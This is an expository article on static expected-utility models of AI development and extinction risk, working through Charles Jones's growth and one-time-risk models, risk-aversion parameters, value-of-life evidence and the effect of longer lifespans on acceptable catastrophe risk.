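# Static expected-utility models of AI development and catastrophe risk

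## The two-state model of an AI development choice

Static expected-utility models of AI development are small mathematical models of whether to build highly capable AI systems, or how intensively to use them, when those systems might make people much richer and longer-lived but might also wipe humanity out. Each model treats this as one choice that affects both the probability of an existential catastrophe and how good the world is if no catastrophe happens. The best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, the quantity that decision theorists use to rank gambles. Each model yields either a best amount of AI use or a cutoff, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still better than holding back.

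*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, weighs faster growth and longer lives against the risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts the expected remaining years of people now alive. William MacAskill and Philip Trammell have weighed humanity's chance of surviving this century against how much a surviving future would be worth. These models share a structure that is easiest to see in slides that Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, prepared for the 2025 NBER Summer Institute, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* Lashkari writes two of Jones's models, the one on growth and a later one on safety spending, as cases of a single formula with two states of the world, catastrophe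 and no catastrophe.

### Expected utility

Someone deciding under uncertainty knows her options and their possible outcomes, but not which outcome will occur. To rank the options by expected utility, she assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for better outcomes. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the option leads to it, then adds up the products. She should choose the option with the largest sum.

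The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when she thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it in any weather, which has a utility of 5. If she leaves it at home, she gets wet if it rains, with a utility of 0, and walks dry and unburdened if it doesn't, with a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4. The best choice therefore depends on the distances between outcomes as well as their order, and anyone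 using expected utility needs a way to measure those distances.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following a suggestion of Frank Ramsey's, gave the standard method for measuring utility in 1944, which uses gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between the two when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility for her is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

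Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this measurement works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two options. Second, her preferences are never circular. Third, if she likes A at least as well as B, she likes any gamble containing A at least as well as the same gamble with B in place of A. Fourth, no outcome is so bad that she would refuse even a tiny chance of it in return for an improvement on what she has. A person meets all four conditions if and only if she behaves as if she had attached a utility to every outcome and always picked the gamble with the higher expected utility.

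Continuity, the last of these conditions, is the hardest to accept when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe. Many people feel that no probability of dying is worth accepting for $10, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. A two-state model of AI requires continuity to hold for human extinction too, so it cannot represent the preferences of someone who would refuse even the smallest chance of extinction for any benefit, however large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) groups other doubts about expected utility theory under unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

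Preferences over gambles determine the distances between outcomes only relative to one another. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff describe the same traveller, and lead to the same choices, as utilities of 1, 4 and 5, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same weather. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Giving human extinction a utility of zero therefore means nothing by itself. What matters is how far above zero the other outcomes are, compared with each other.

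### Catastrophe, planner and background risk

The catastrophe in these models is an existential one. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The extinction has to be premature because, as Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also counts a collapse of civilization without recovery, and a dystopia in which civilization stands but remains locked into a terrible form. A two-state model treats all of these as one outcome with one utility. Jones uses the narrowest and clearest definition, in which every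 human dies.

A model is static when it contains one choice and no later chance to learn, wait or change course. Time can still appear in the equations. Jones lets people use an advanced AI for T periods, but he calls the set-up "essentially static" because all the growth and risk occur at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. Choosing T therefore amounts to choosing how intensively to use the AI.

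In most of these models, a planner makes the choice. The planner is an imagined single decision-maker who counts everyone's welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are defined for each person separately and cannot simply be added across people, so a planner needs an extra assumption. Jones assumes that all N people have the same utility function u and the same consumption c. Welfare counts for less the further in the future it is, at a discount rate ρ, so total welfare is Nu(c)/ρ. N and ρ scale the benefits and losses equally, so they cancel, and the planner makes the same choice as one typical person would.

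Background risk is the risk of death or catastrophe that remains if nobody builds the AI. Modellers usually express it as a hazard rate, the probability of the event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of avoiding the event for T years is e^(−hT). *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) uses a hazard of 0.1% a year to illustrate humanity's risk of extinction from causes other than AGI. Over a century, that comes to about 9.5% rather than 10%, because extinction can happen only once.

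### The formula

Call the action a. It might be a yes or a no, a number of years of AI use, or a sum of money. Write π(a) for the probability of catastrophe if the planner takes that action, u_C(a) for the utility of the outcome with the catastrophe, and u_N(a) for the utility of the outcome without it. (Lashkari's own subscript for the catastrophe is EC.) The planner then chooses a to maximise

π(a) · u_C(a) + (1 − π(a)) · u_N(a).

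In Jones's growth model, the choice a is T, the intensity of AI use. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard from running the AI. Catastrophe has utility zero, and survivors get utility u(c₀e^(gT)), where consumption starts at c₀ and grows at rate g. In Jones's safety model, a is x, the amount spent on making AI safer out of an income y. Spending lowers the probability of catastrophe but leaves only y − x to consume this period, whether or not catastrophe follows. A catastrophe eliminates the discounted value of everything after this period. Lashkari makes clear how similar the two models are, although the papers look quite different.

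The probability in the two-state formula depends on the action, as in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which uses probabilities conditional on the act. In Leonard Savage's version, the one economists know best, the chooser's action can't affect the states of the world or their probabilities. That is awkward for many real choices. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, how long he lives is an obvious "state", but it depends on whether he quits. Jeffrey's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Savage's, handles such cases easily. One could rewrite the formula in Savage's style, with states such as "advanced AI is hard to control" and "advanced AI is easy to control". This would take more bookkeeping but wouldn't change the expected utilities.

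### A little more or a little less

Suppose that a can vary smoothly, like hours of use or dollars of spending. Raise it by a small amount. Expected utility changes for three reasons: the catastrophe outcome becomes slightly better or worse, so does the outcome without a catastrophe, and some probability moves from one to the other. At the best choice these effects cancel, since otherwise a small step in one direction would be an improvement. Differentiating the formula with respect to a, setting the result to zero and collecting terms gives the marginal condition, in which a prime marks a rate of change:

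π · u_C′ + (1 − π) · u_N′ = (u_N − u_C) · π′

The left side is the gain from slightly increasing a in each state, weighted by that state's probability. The first term, for catastrophe, is zero in Jones's growth model because the dead gain nothing from extra consumption. The second term, for survival, is the gain from extra AI use making people richer. The right side is the expected loss from that extra use, which is the added probability of catastrophe, π′, times the utility a catastrophe would destroy, u_N − u_C. More use is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

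For safety spending, all the signs reverse. An extra dollar reduces the probability of catastrophe, so π′ is negative, and it reduces consumption, so the terms on the left are also negative. The condition then balances the consumption people give up against the reduction in risk multiplied by the stakes.

The first-order condition identifies a maximum only if expected utility is a hill-shaped function of a, because the condition also holds at the bottom of a valley. The maximum may also lie at the edge of the feasible range. If even the first unit of AI use lowers expected utility, the planner should use none, and no value of a satisfies the condition.

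### Yes or no

Often the question is cruder: build the thing or don't. Let U0 be the utility of the world without the AI and U1 the utility of the world with it if all goes well. For the moment, not building carries no risk of catastrophe, while building carries a probability δ, now a single one-time risk instead of a yearly hazard. Going ahead has the higher expected utility when

(1 − δ) · U1 + δ · u_C > U0.

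Solving for the δ at which the two sides are equal gives the risk cutoff:

δ* = (U1 − U0) / (U1 − u_C)

The numerator is what success would add to the status quo. The denominator is the whole distance from catastrophe to success. If u_C is zero, the expression shrinks to δ* = 1 − U0/U1, the form in which Jones uses it. Moving the zero of the scale or changing its unit leaves the longer expression alone, as it should, because both cancel out of a ratio of differences. The shorter one is safe only for someone who has really put the zero at the catastrophe and measured U0 and U1 from there. (What else the catastrophe might be worth, and how much turns on it, is a matter of its own.)

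The cutoff is slightly circular. If catastrophe takes the place of Amsterdam, the status quo that of Bangkok and successful AI that of Cardiff, δ* is the probability of the worst outcome at which the chooser is indifferent between the lottery and the status quo. Someone who already knew how she felt about that gamble would learn nothing from the formula. The formula is useful when U0 and U1 come from another source, such as evidence on what people pay to avoid small risks of death, or a count of years of life.

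Bostrom objects that comparisons of this sort make not building look safer than it is. He rejects the popular analogy between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares development to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation but will die fairly soon without it. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that humanity also faces existential risks unrelated to AI.

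The formula can take this in, though the two kinds of background risk go into different places. Ordinary deaths make the world without AI worse than it would otherwise be, so they lower U0. A background risk of existential catastrophe needs a probability of its own, b. The option of not building is then worth (1 − b) · U0 + b · u_C, and the cutoff becomes

δ* = (U1 − U0 + b · (U0 − u_C)) / (U1 − u_C),

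or 1 − (1 − b) · U0/U1 if the catastrophe has utility zero. Background risk raises the cutoff. In the special case where success would leave life no better than it is now, only safer, the cutoff equals b: build if the AI is less dangerous than the dangers it would remove.

The calculation assumes that a successful AI abolishes the background risk. If the same bioweapons and wars threaten humanity with or without it, b reduces the value of both options in the same proportion and the cutoff drops back to 1 − U0/U1. The period over which the background hazard is added up matters at least as much. Binder, who assumes that a successful system protects against other dangers, concludes that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed positive level, humanity should eventually deploy a superintelligent system however dangerous it is, because the alternative is certain extinction. In the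 static formula, this amounts to letting b climb towards 1. Over one century, with Binder's 0.1% a year, b is only about a tenth. Two planners who agree about every yearly risk can therefore get very different cutoffs if one looks ahead a hundred years and the other ten thousand.

### An example with numbers

Let the status quo be worth 100, successful AI 130 and catastrophe 0, with no background risk. The cutoff is 30/130, or 23%. Suppose that the actual probability of catastrophe from building is 20%. Going ahead has an expected utility of 0.8 × 130 = 104, against 100 for staying put, and so the yes/no model approves. (A background risk of 10% that the AI would remove lifts the cutoff to 31%.)

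The model can also allow partial use of the AI, with a running from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). The benefits grow in proportion to use, so u_N = 100 + 30a. The risk grows with the square of use, so π = 0.2a². Light use is therefore fairly safe, but each equal increase in use adds more risk than the last. At full use, the risk and benefit are the same as in the yes-or-no choice.

| Use of the AI, a | Probability of catastrophe | Utility without catastrophe | Expected utility |
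|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 107.5 | 106.2 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 115 | 109.3 |
| 0.59 | 7% | 117.8 | 109.5 |
| 0.75 | 11.25% | 122.5 | 108.7 |
| 1 | 20% | 130 | 104 |

Expected utility peaks at 109.5 when use is about 0.59, where the risk of catastrophe is 7%. At that point, the marginal gain from more use, (1 − 0.07) × 30, equals the marginal loss from the added risk, 117.8 × 0.4 × 0.59. Both are about 27.9. At full use, the marginal loss is 52, more than twice the marginal gain of 24.

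The yes/no comparison still favors full use, since 104 is more than 100, but the cutoff establishes only that full use is better than no use. The first half of the possible use brings half of the benefit and a quarter of the risk, while the second half brings the same benefit with three times as much risk. The second half isn't worth its added risk, which the yes/no comparison hides by combining the two halves. When someone reports that a 20% risk falls below the cutoff, it is fair to ask what other options were available.

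How much this matters depends on the shape of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe rose in simple proportion to use, as 0.2a, the best use would be about 0.83 and the expected utility 104.2, hardly better than full use. If the entire 20% came with any use at all, because the danger lay in switching the system on, then partial use would be the worst idea available: all of the risk for some of the benefit. The yes/no question would be the right one after all. Jones has a model of each sort. In the growth model the hazard builds up with every further period of use, and the planner chooses how far to go. In a second model in the same paper a one-time risk strikes at the moment of adoption, and the planner can only accept it or decline. Algebra cannot settle which of these is closer to the truth about AI. (Neither menu includes waiting until the AI is safer, which takes a dynamic model.)

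### Where the utilities come from

The numbers 100 and 130 are made up. To choose less arbitrary numbers, economists need to know how much better off people are when they consume more and how much better off they are for being alive, and they have a standard tool for each.

For consumption it is a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

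The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures the curvature of the utility function and determines how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The utility of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), so with γ = 2, someone whose consumption doubles gets only a quarter as much from the next dollar as before. When γ is above 1, utility stays below a ceiling of ū, however rich people become. The constant ū is also needed because death has utility zero and the other term in the formula is negative when γ is above 1, so without ū every life would rank below death.

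Economists measure the value of being alive with the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by that reduction. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Jones uses roughly this figure for a 40-year-old American. Lashkari derives the measure from a two-state model in which a person dies with a small probability p and otherwise enjoys utility u(w), where w is what she has to live on. The extra w that would compensate her for a slight increase in p, divided by that increase, is u/u′, the utility of being alive divided by the utility of one more dollar. A planner facing a large risk to everyone needs this same ratio, and evidence about small risks to individuals provides an estimate of it. Extrapolating that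 far is open to doubt, since nobody has observed people paying to avoid a 20% chance of human extinction.

Put these pieces into the marginal condition for Jones's growth model. The catastrophe has utility zero, so the first term disappears, and what remains is

e^(−δT) · u′(c) · g · c = u(c) · δ · e^(−δT).

The survival probability cancels, and dividing both sides by δ · u′(c) · c leaves u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ. The left side is the value of a year of life, v(c), measured in years of a person's consumption. A $10 million value of life spread over 40 remaining years comes to $250,000 a year, and with annual consumption at around $40,000, Jones puts v(c) in the United States today at about 6. The right side is the growth the AI brings per period divided by the hazard it brings. The planner keeps the AI running as long as g/δ is larger than v(c). Rising consumption increases v(c) until the two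 are equal, and the planner then stops. How soon that happens depends heavily on γ. With a hazard of 1% and growth of 10%, Jones's planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if γ is 1, and a 4% chance if γ is 2.

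## How much extinction risk higher consumption can justify

In Jones's growth model, the planner accepts far more risk when γ is 1 than when it is 2 because she uses the AI for longer before stopping. The AI is equally useful and equally dangerous in both cases.

With Jones's figures, a 1% chance of ending the world is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, because a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. The first period of AI use raises consumption by 10%, so the planner starts. She stops when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, because the loss from the next period's risk would then equal the gain in consumption. Since all the growth and risk arrive at once, the discount rate doesn't affect this comparison, and the planner stops at the same point however much she cares about the distant future.

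Jones assumes a generous growth rate of 10% a year. American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, and in a standard growth model, 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does. Jones describes his two values for the annual extinction risk, 1% and 2%, as "completely made up".

### Stopping at ten

The remaining question is how much richer people must become before a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption instead of 6. If consumption is measured in multiples of today's American average, so that c₀ = 1, the CRRA utility function gives v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1, and v(c) = ū · c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ > 1. Jones chooses the constant ū separately for each γ so that v equals 6 at today's consumption.

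| γ | Condition for stopping | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Years of use | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c = 10 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 = 10 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 = 10 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1 (log utility), the value of a life-year rises with the logarithm of consumption. To raise that value by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and living standards in the United States are about 50 times those of the least developed countries. With γ = 2, the value of a life-year rises linearly with consumption, and a 57% increase in consumption is enough to raise it by 4. With γ = 3, it rises with the square of consumption.

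Even by her own utility function, the planner with log utility gains little from her gamble. Life today has a utility of 6, and life with 55 times the consumption has a utility of 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth 6.7, so she accepts a one-third chance that everyone dies for a 12% increase in expected utility. A planner with γ = 2 would be much worse off taking the same gamble. The 55-fold increase in consumption raises her utility only from 6 to 6.98, and a two-thirds chance of that is worth 4.7, less than the 6 she has today.

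If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first period is 12%, while the gain is still only 10%, so none of the three planners uses the AI. They agree because all three value a life-year at 6 today, and the decision to start depends only on that number. They would start only if the hazard were below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones concludes that decisions under log utility are very sensitive to the size of the hazard. They are, but they change without a sudden jump between his two values. At 1.5% a year, the planner with log utility would use the AI for 6.7 years and accept a risk of 9.5%.

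Under log utility, the same formula also has the odd consequence that the planner accepts more total risk when the AI is safer per year, because she uses it for so much longer. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, she would run it for 940 years and accept a 61% chance of extinction, while consumption grew by a factor of more than 10^40. With γ = 2, she accepts a total risk of at most about 5.4% at any hazard.

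The model also leaves out the growth that people would enjoy without the AI, so part of the apparent benefit of AI is growth that would have happened anyway. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) adds 2% growth in the years when the AI is off and lets the risk build up over time. With γ at 1.01, which is almost log utility, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, a hazard of 1% and growth of 10%, the same change makes it best not to use the AI at all unless the planner discounts the future at more than about 7% a year.

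### A single gamble on unlimited wealth

Jones's second model, in which the planner accepts or declines a one-time risk, does include ordinary growth. If humanity survives the AI's adoption, consumption grows by 10% a year forever instead of 2%, or else it becomes infinite immediately, which is the economist's extreme version of a technological singularity. The planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year, and people die at a rate of 1% a year, so in effect a year's utility counts for 2% less with each year that passes. (An AI that also reduced ordinary mortality would justify far more risk, but here it affects only consumption.)

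The cutoff is still 1 − U0/U1, but U0 and U1 are now the discounted utilities of whole futures. Each future can be converted to a constant yearly utility with the same discounted total. With γ = 2, this yearly utility is 6.5 for ordinary growth, 6.83 for 10% growth, and 7, the maximum, for infinite consumption. Therefore, 10% growth justifies an extinction risk of up to 0.33/6.83, or 4.9%, and infinite consumption justifies a risk of up to 0.5/7, or 7.1%.

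| γ | Ceiling on utility (today = 6) | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The ceiling on utility, ū, explains the last column. Catastrophe reduces utility to zero, while success can raise it only from its present level to ū. With γ = 2, that gap is one seventh (14%) of the scale from zero to ū. Ordinary growth would close half of the gap anyway, in discounted terms, so AI adds only the other half, or 7.1% of the scale. With γ = 3, the gap is only a thirteenth of the scale, and ordinary growth closes two thirds of it. At γ = 1.01, utility is still bounded, but the ceiling is so far above the present level that nearly any gamble to reach it looks good.

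If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, so any positive probability of reaching it is infinitely valuable. The planner should then accept any extinction risk short of certainty, even a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of the singularity.

*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones as saying that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". For γ of 2 or 3, that is about right when comparing the welfare of the two futures (6.83 and 7), but their gains over ordinary growth still differ by half. The claim fails for γ near 1, where the extinction risk cutoff is 35% for 10% growth and 93% for a singularity.

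A bounded utility function also changes the effect of patience. If the planner discounts the future less, the highest extinction risk they would accept for infinite consumption falls, approaching zero as the discount rate does. With γ = 2, cutting the effective rate from 2% to 0.55% lowers this cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. Ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the upper bound on utility, so the AI only gets them there sooner, and a patient planner won't risk a very long future for that.

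All of these cutoffs come from the 2023 working paper. In slides on his later model, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarizes the published article as giving a cutoff of 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The lower figure fits γ = 3, but for γ = 2 the working paper's formula and parameters do give 4.9%. According to the May 2024 SIEPR article, he started from 4%. The argument doesn't depend on whether the number is 2% or 5%, but anyone quoting it for γ = 2 should say which version it comes from.

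### Rich and poor

People consume very different amounts, although the calculations so far have used the same amount for everyone. Jones points out that people should therefore feel very differently about the gamble. If γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of their own consumption to someone who consumes $20,000 a year, 6 years to someone who consumes $40,000, and 13 years to someone who consumes $80,000. The first would start using the AI at any hazard below 4% a year, the second below 1.7%, and the third below about 0.8%.

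If all three people share the same utility function, they also agree on the consumption level at which to stop the AI. At a hazard of 1%, that level is about $63,000 a year, the 57% gain in the table. The person on $20,000 starts further below it, so she would run the AI for 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. The person on $80,000 is already above it and wants no AI at all. With log utility they disagree much less, and the three would accept extinction risks of 37%, 33% and 28%.

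Extinction would kill everyone, so only one of these choices can be carried out. In the SIEPR article, Jones suggests that poorer countries may tolerate more risk than the United States. He also worries that AI entrepreneurs "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". In the model, their wealth should make them more cautious than average. If they are bolder, they must either have a lower γ or expect their own consumption to grow faster than the rate the model gives everyone.

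The comparison with poorer people also reveals a weakness in the higher values of γ. With γ = 2 and a ceiling of 7, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. A great many people live on less than that, and the function assigns their lives a lower utility than death. Jones repeats an observation by the economist Sherwin Rosen that a year of life can't be worth less than a year's consumption, because people must be alive to consume anything. With γ = 2, v(c) drops below 1, which violates this condition, at about $11,400 a year. Utility itself reaches zero at about $11,100 with γ = 3, but only at around $100 with log utility.

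One could give poorer people a different ū, or use the function only for people near the American average. With either change, a single curve would no longer run from poverty to unlimited wealth, and the cutoffs for a singularity depend on the high-wealth end of that curve.

### The evidence on curvature

Jones briefly defends setting γ above 1. He finds it "unappealing" that a planner with γ of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain annihilation for infinite consumption, and he notes that a large economic literature concentrates on values above 1. In his 2025 slides on safety spending, he uses 2 as the baseline and gives the intuition that people who already live well don't need a fourth flat-screen TV but do need more years to enjoy what they have.

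It is reasonable to reject an assumption because of what it implies. But if a value of γ is chosen partly because the alternative would justify recklessness, that value isn't independent evidence for caution.

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, agrees with Jones that γ should exceed 1 and puts the measured value at around 1.5. At that value, the second model's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption, well above the results for γ = 2. Harsimony also argues from finance that an investor with log utility would follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to maximize long-run growth in wealth, and that this rule produces very risky portfolios in practice, perhaps because it is so sensitive to mistaken probabilities. This is a good reason for prudence when the odds are uncertain, but it provides little evidence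 about how much people value extra consumption, which is what γ is supposed to measure here.

Lashkari tests γ against the kind of evidence that Jones uses to set v(c) at 6. The value of a statistical life is the ratio u/u′. If someone's consumption rises by 1%, her utility u rises by 1/v(c) percent, or about a sixth of a percent, because a year of life is worth six times her consumption. The utility of another dollar, u′, falls by γ percent, so the ratio rises by γ + 1/6 percent. This number is the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, the percentage by which people's valuation of their own safety rises when they become 1% richer.

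Economists can estimate the elasticity by comparing what richer and poorer people give up to avoid small risks of death. Citing Viscusi and Aldy (2003), the OECD (2012) and Viscusi and Masterman (2017), among others, Lashkari puts it between 0.5 and 1. Subtracting a sixth leaves γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. Jones's γ values of 2 and 3 would require elasticities of about 2.2 and 3.2. Even log utility, where γ is 1, would require about 1.2, slightly above the top of Lashkari's range.

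This disagreement arises at consumption levels where there are already plenty of people to compare. With γ = 2 and a 1% hazard, the planner stops when average consumption has risen from $40,000 to $63,000, because the model implies that the value of a statistical life has by then risen from $10 million to $26 million. With an elasticity of 1, it would have risen only to about $16 million, and with an elasticity of 0.5, to less than $13 million.

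Using the lower values of γ doesn't give a better answer, though. The planner in the growth model stops because a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption as people get richer, which happens only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, a life-year is always worth 6 years of consumption, so a planner who has reason to start never has reason to stop. If γ is below 1, the case for continuing gets stronger as people get richer. With γ at 0.5, for example, each extra year of AI use eventually adds about 5% to the survivors' utility and removes 1% of the probability that anyone survives. Expected utility therefore grows without limit as T increases, even though the chance of survival goes to zero, so no value of T is best.

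The second model also gives extreme results. When γ is 0.8 or below, utility under 10% growth rises at least as fast as the planner discounts it, so the discounted total is infinite even without a singularity. The cutoff for ordinary fast growth is then 100%. A planner who used Lashkari's range in Jones's equations would therefore adopt almost any AI, however dangerous.

A defender of γ = 2 could reply that the estimates describe people at present incomes, while the CRRA function applies one value of γ to every level of consumption. Utility might curve gently at $60,000 a year and sharply at $2 million. A more flexible utility function could combine an elasticity below 1 today with a ceiling on how much utility wealth can ever add. The planner would then probably want much more growth than Jones's γ = 2 planner does, and would still refuse large risks for a singularity. But the height of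 the ceiling would be a separate assumption, because evidence on today's elasticity can't determine it.

### From small risks to a 55-fold gain

The value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of death of about 1 in 10,000. It determines the slope of the utility function at today's consumption, relative to the difference in utility between being alive and dead, but not the rest of the curve. The table below shows how much the rest of the curve matters, using four utility functions that all match Jones's figure of 6 for today's value of a life-year. Each entry is the level of consumption, as a multiple of today's, that would exactly compensate someone for a one-time risk of death.

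| One-time risk of death | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.78 | 1.95 | 3.00 | no amount |
| One in three | 6.25 | 20 | no amount | no amount |

At a risk of 1%, the utility functions are practically indistinguishable, and at 1 in 10,000 no survey or wage study could tell them apart. At one in three, a person with γ = 0.5 would require about six times her present consumption to accept the risk, a person with log utility would require twenty times, and people with the other two functions would refuse any offer. Someone who multiplied the $10 million by one third and spread the result over 40 years would conclude that tripling consumption was enough. Studies of small risks can't settle which of these answers is right.

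Comparing people with different incomes helps estimate the middle of the curve, but a 55-fold gain would take the average American to about $2.2 million a year. Very few people consume that much, and they do so in a world where others don't. This lack of data affects some of Jones's results more than others. The 4.5 years of use for γ = 2 depend on how people value life at incomes that are common today, where the estimates are evidence against γ = 2. The 40 years for log utility depend on a mostly unobserved part of the curve, and the singularity cutoffs depend on the curve's limit as consumption grows.

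For those cutoffs, it may be better to set γ aside and ask how much better than an average American life a life could become through consumption alone, counting death as zero. The limit is one sixth better with γ = 2, one twelfth better with γ = 3, and more than sixteen times better with γ = 1.01. Choosing γ = 2 therefore means taking a fairly strong view of what money can do for people, and choosing γ = 1.01 means taking an extravagant one. Someone who thought unlimited wealth could make life 50% better would accept an extinction risk of up to one third for it, if the alternative were to stay at today's level of consumption.

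"Consumption alone" also raises a difficulty that Houlden credits to Trammell. Jones sets the ceiling from what people now pay for safety, which reflects the goods available today. A person with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could have bought any number of horses and palaces but no antibiotics, and would presumably have had a worse life than a person with infinite wealth now. New products may therefore raise the ceiling itself. This changes the comparison less than it seems to if ordinary progress would produce the same products a little later. But if they could come only from the AI, and they raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the largest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth would rise from 14% to 25%, again assuming no growth without the AI.

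## How much risk longer lives can justify

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth can't justify much risk of extinction. But Jones finds that an AI that lengthened people's lives could justify a much larger risk, whatever the value of γ.

He explains this by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A 1% chance of dying of heart disease this year and a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe reduce a person's chance of being alive next year by the same amount. Suppose that people in the growth model also die of ordinary causes at a rate m. A person's chance of surviving T periods of AI use is then e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. If using the AI adds 0.3 percentage points to δ and takes 0.5 off m, she is more likely to survive with it than without it, and she can see this without working out what consumption is worth to her. (The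 comparison treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, which, as Jones notes, goes against many people's instincts.)

### Doubling the human lifespan

Jones quantifies this in his second model, which has a one-time risk. A successful AI now cuts ordinary mortality from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The first and last columns below give his cutoffs for an AI that also raises growth to 10%. The middle column applies his formula to an AI that lowers mortality but leaves growth at 2%.

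| γ | Faster growth only | Lower mortality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

The middle column barely changes with γ. Without the AI, the planner discounts each year's welfare at 2%, of which 1% is mortality, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Lower mortality reduces the rate to 1.5% and raises the value to 66.7 years. Exchanging 50 years for a chance at 66.7 justifies a risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%. This calculation doesn't depend on the utility function, which accounts only for the remaining few percentage points, because people who live longer see more of the later, richer years.

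The dispute about curvature therefore matters much less when lifespans also increase. A planner with γ = 3 would refuse a 2% risk for fast growth alone, but would accept a 25% risk for the same growth with a doubled lifespan.

### Discounting the future less

Doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of only about 25%, instead of the 50% it would justify without discounting, because the planner discounts the added years, most of which are far in the future. A lower discount rate makes longer lives more valuable, but it also makes a catastrophe a greater loss. Jones works out which effect is larger for an AI that brings unlimited wealth.

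Let r₀ be the rate at which the planner discounts a year's welfare without the AI, including mortality, and r₁ the rate with it. Let K be the cutoff for unlimited wealth when the AI doesn't affect mortality. Jones's formula can then be written as

1 − δ* = (r₁ / r₀) · (1 − K).

The table shows each part for γ = 2. Jones calculates the first and last rows, and the middle row uses the same formula.

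| r₀ | r₁ | r₁ / r₀ | K (wealth only) | δ* (wealth and lower mortality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 7.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.8% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 0.05% | 0.09 | 3.1% | 91% |

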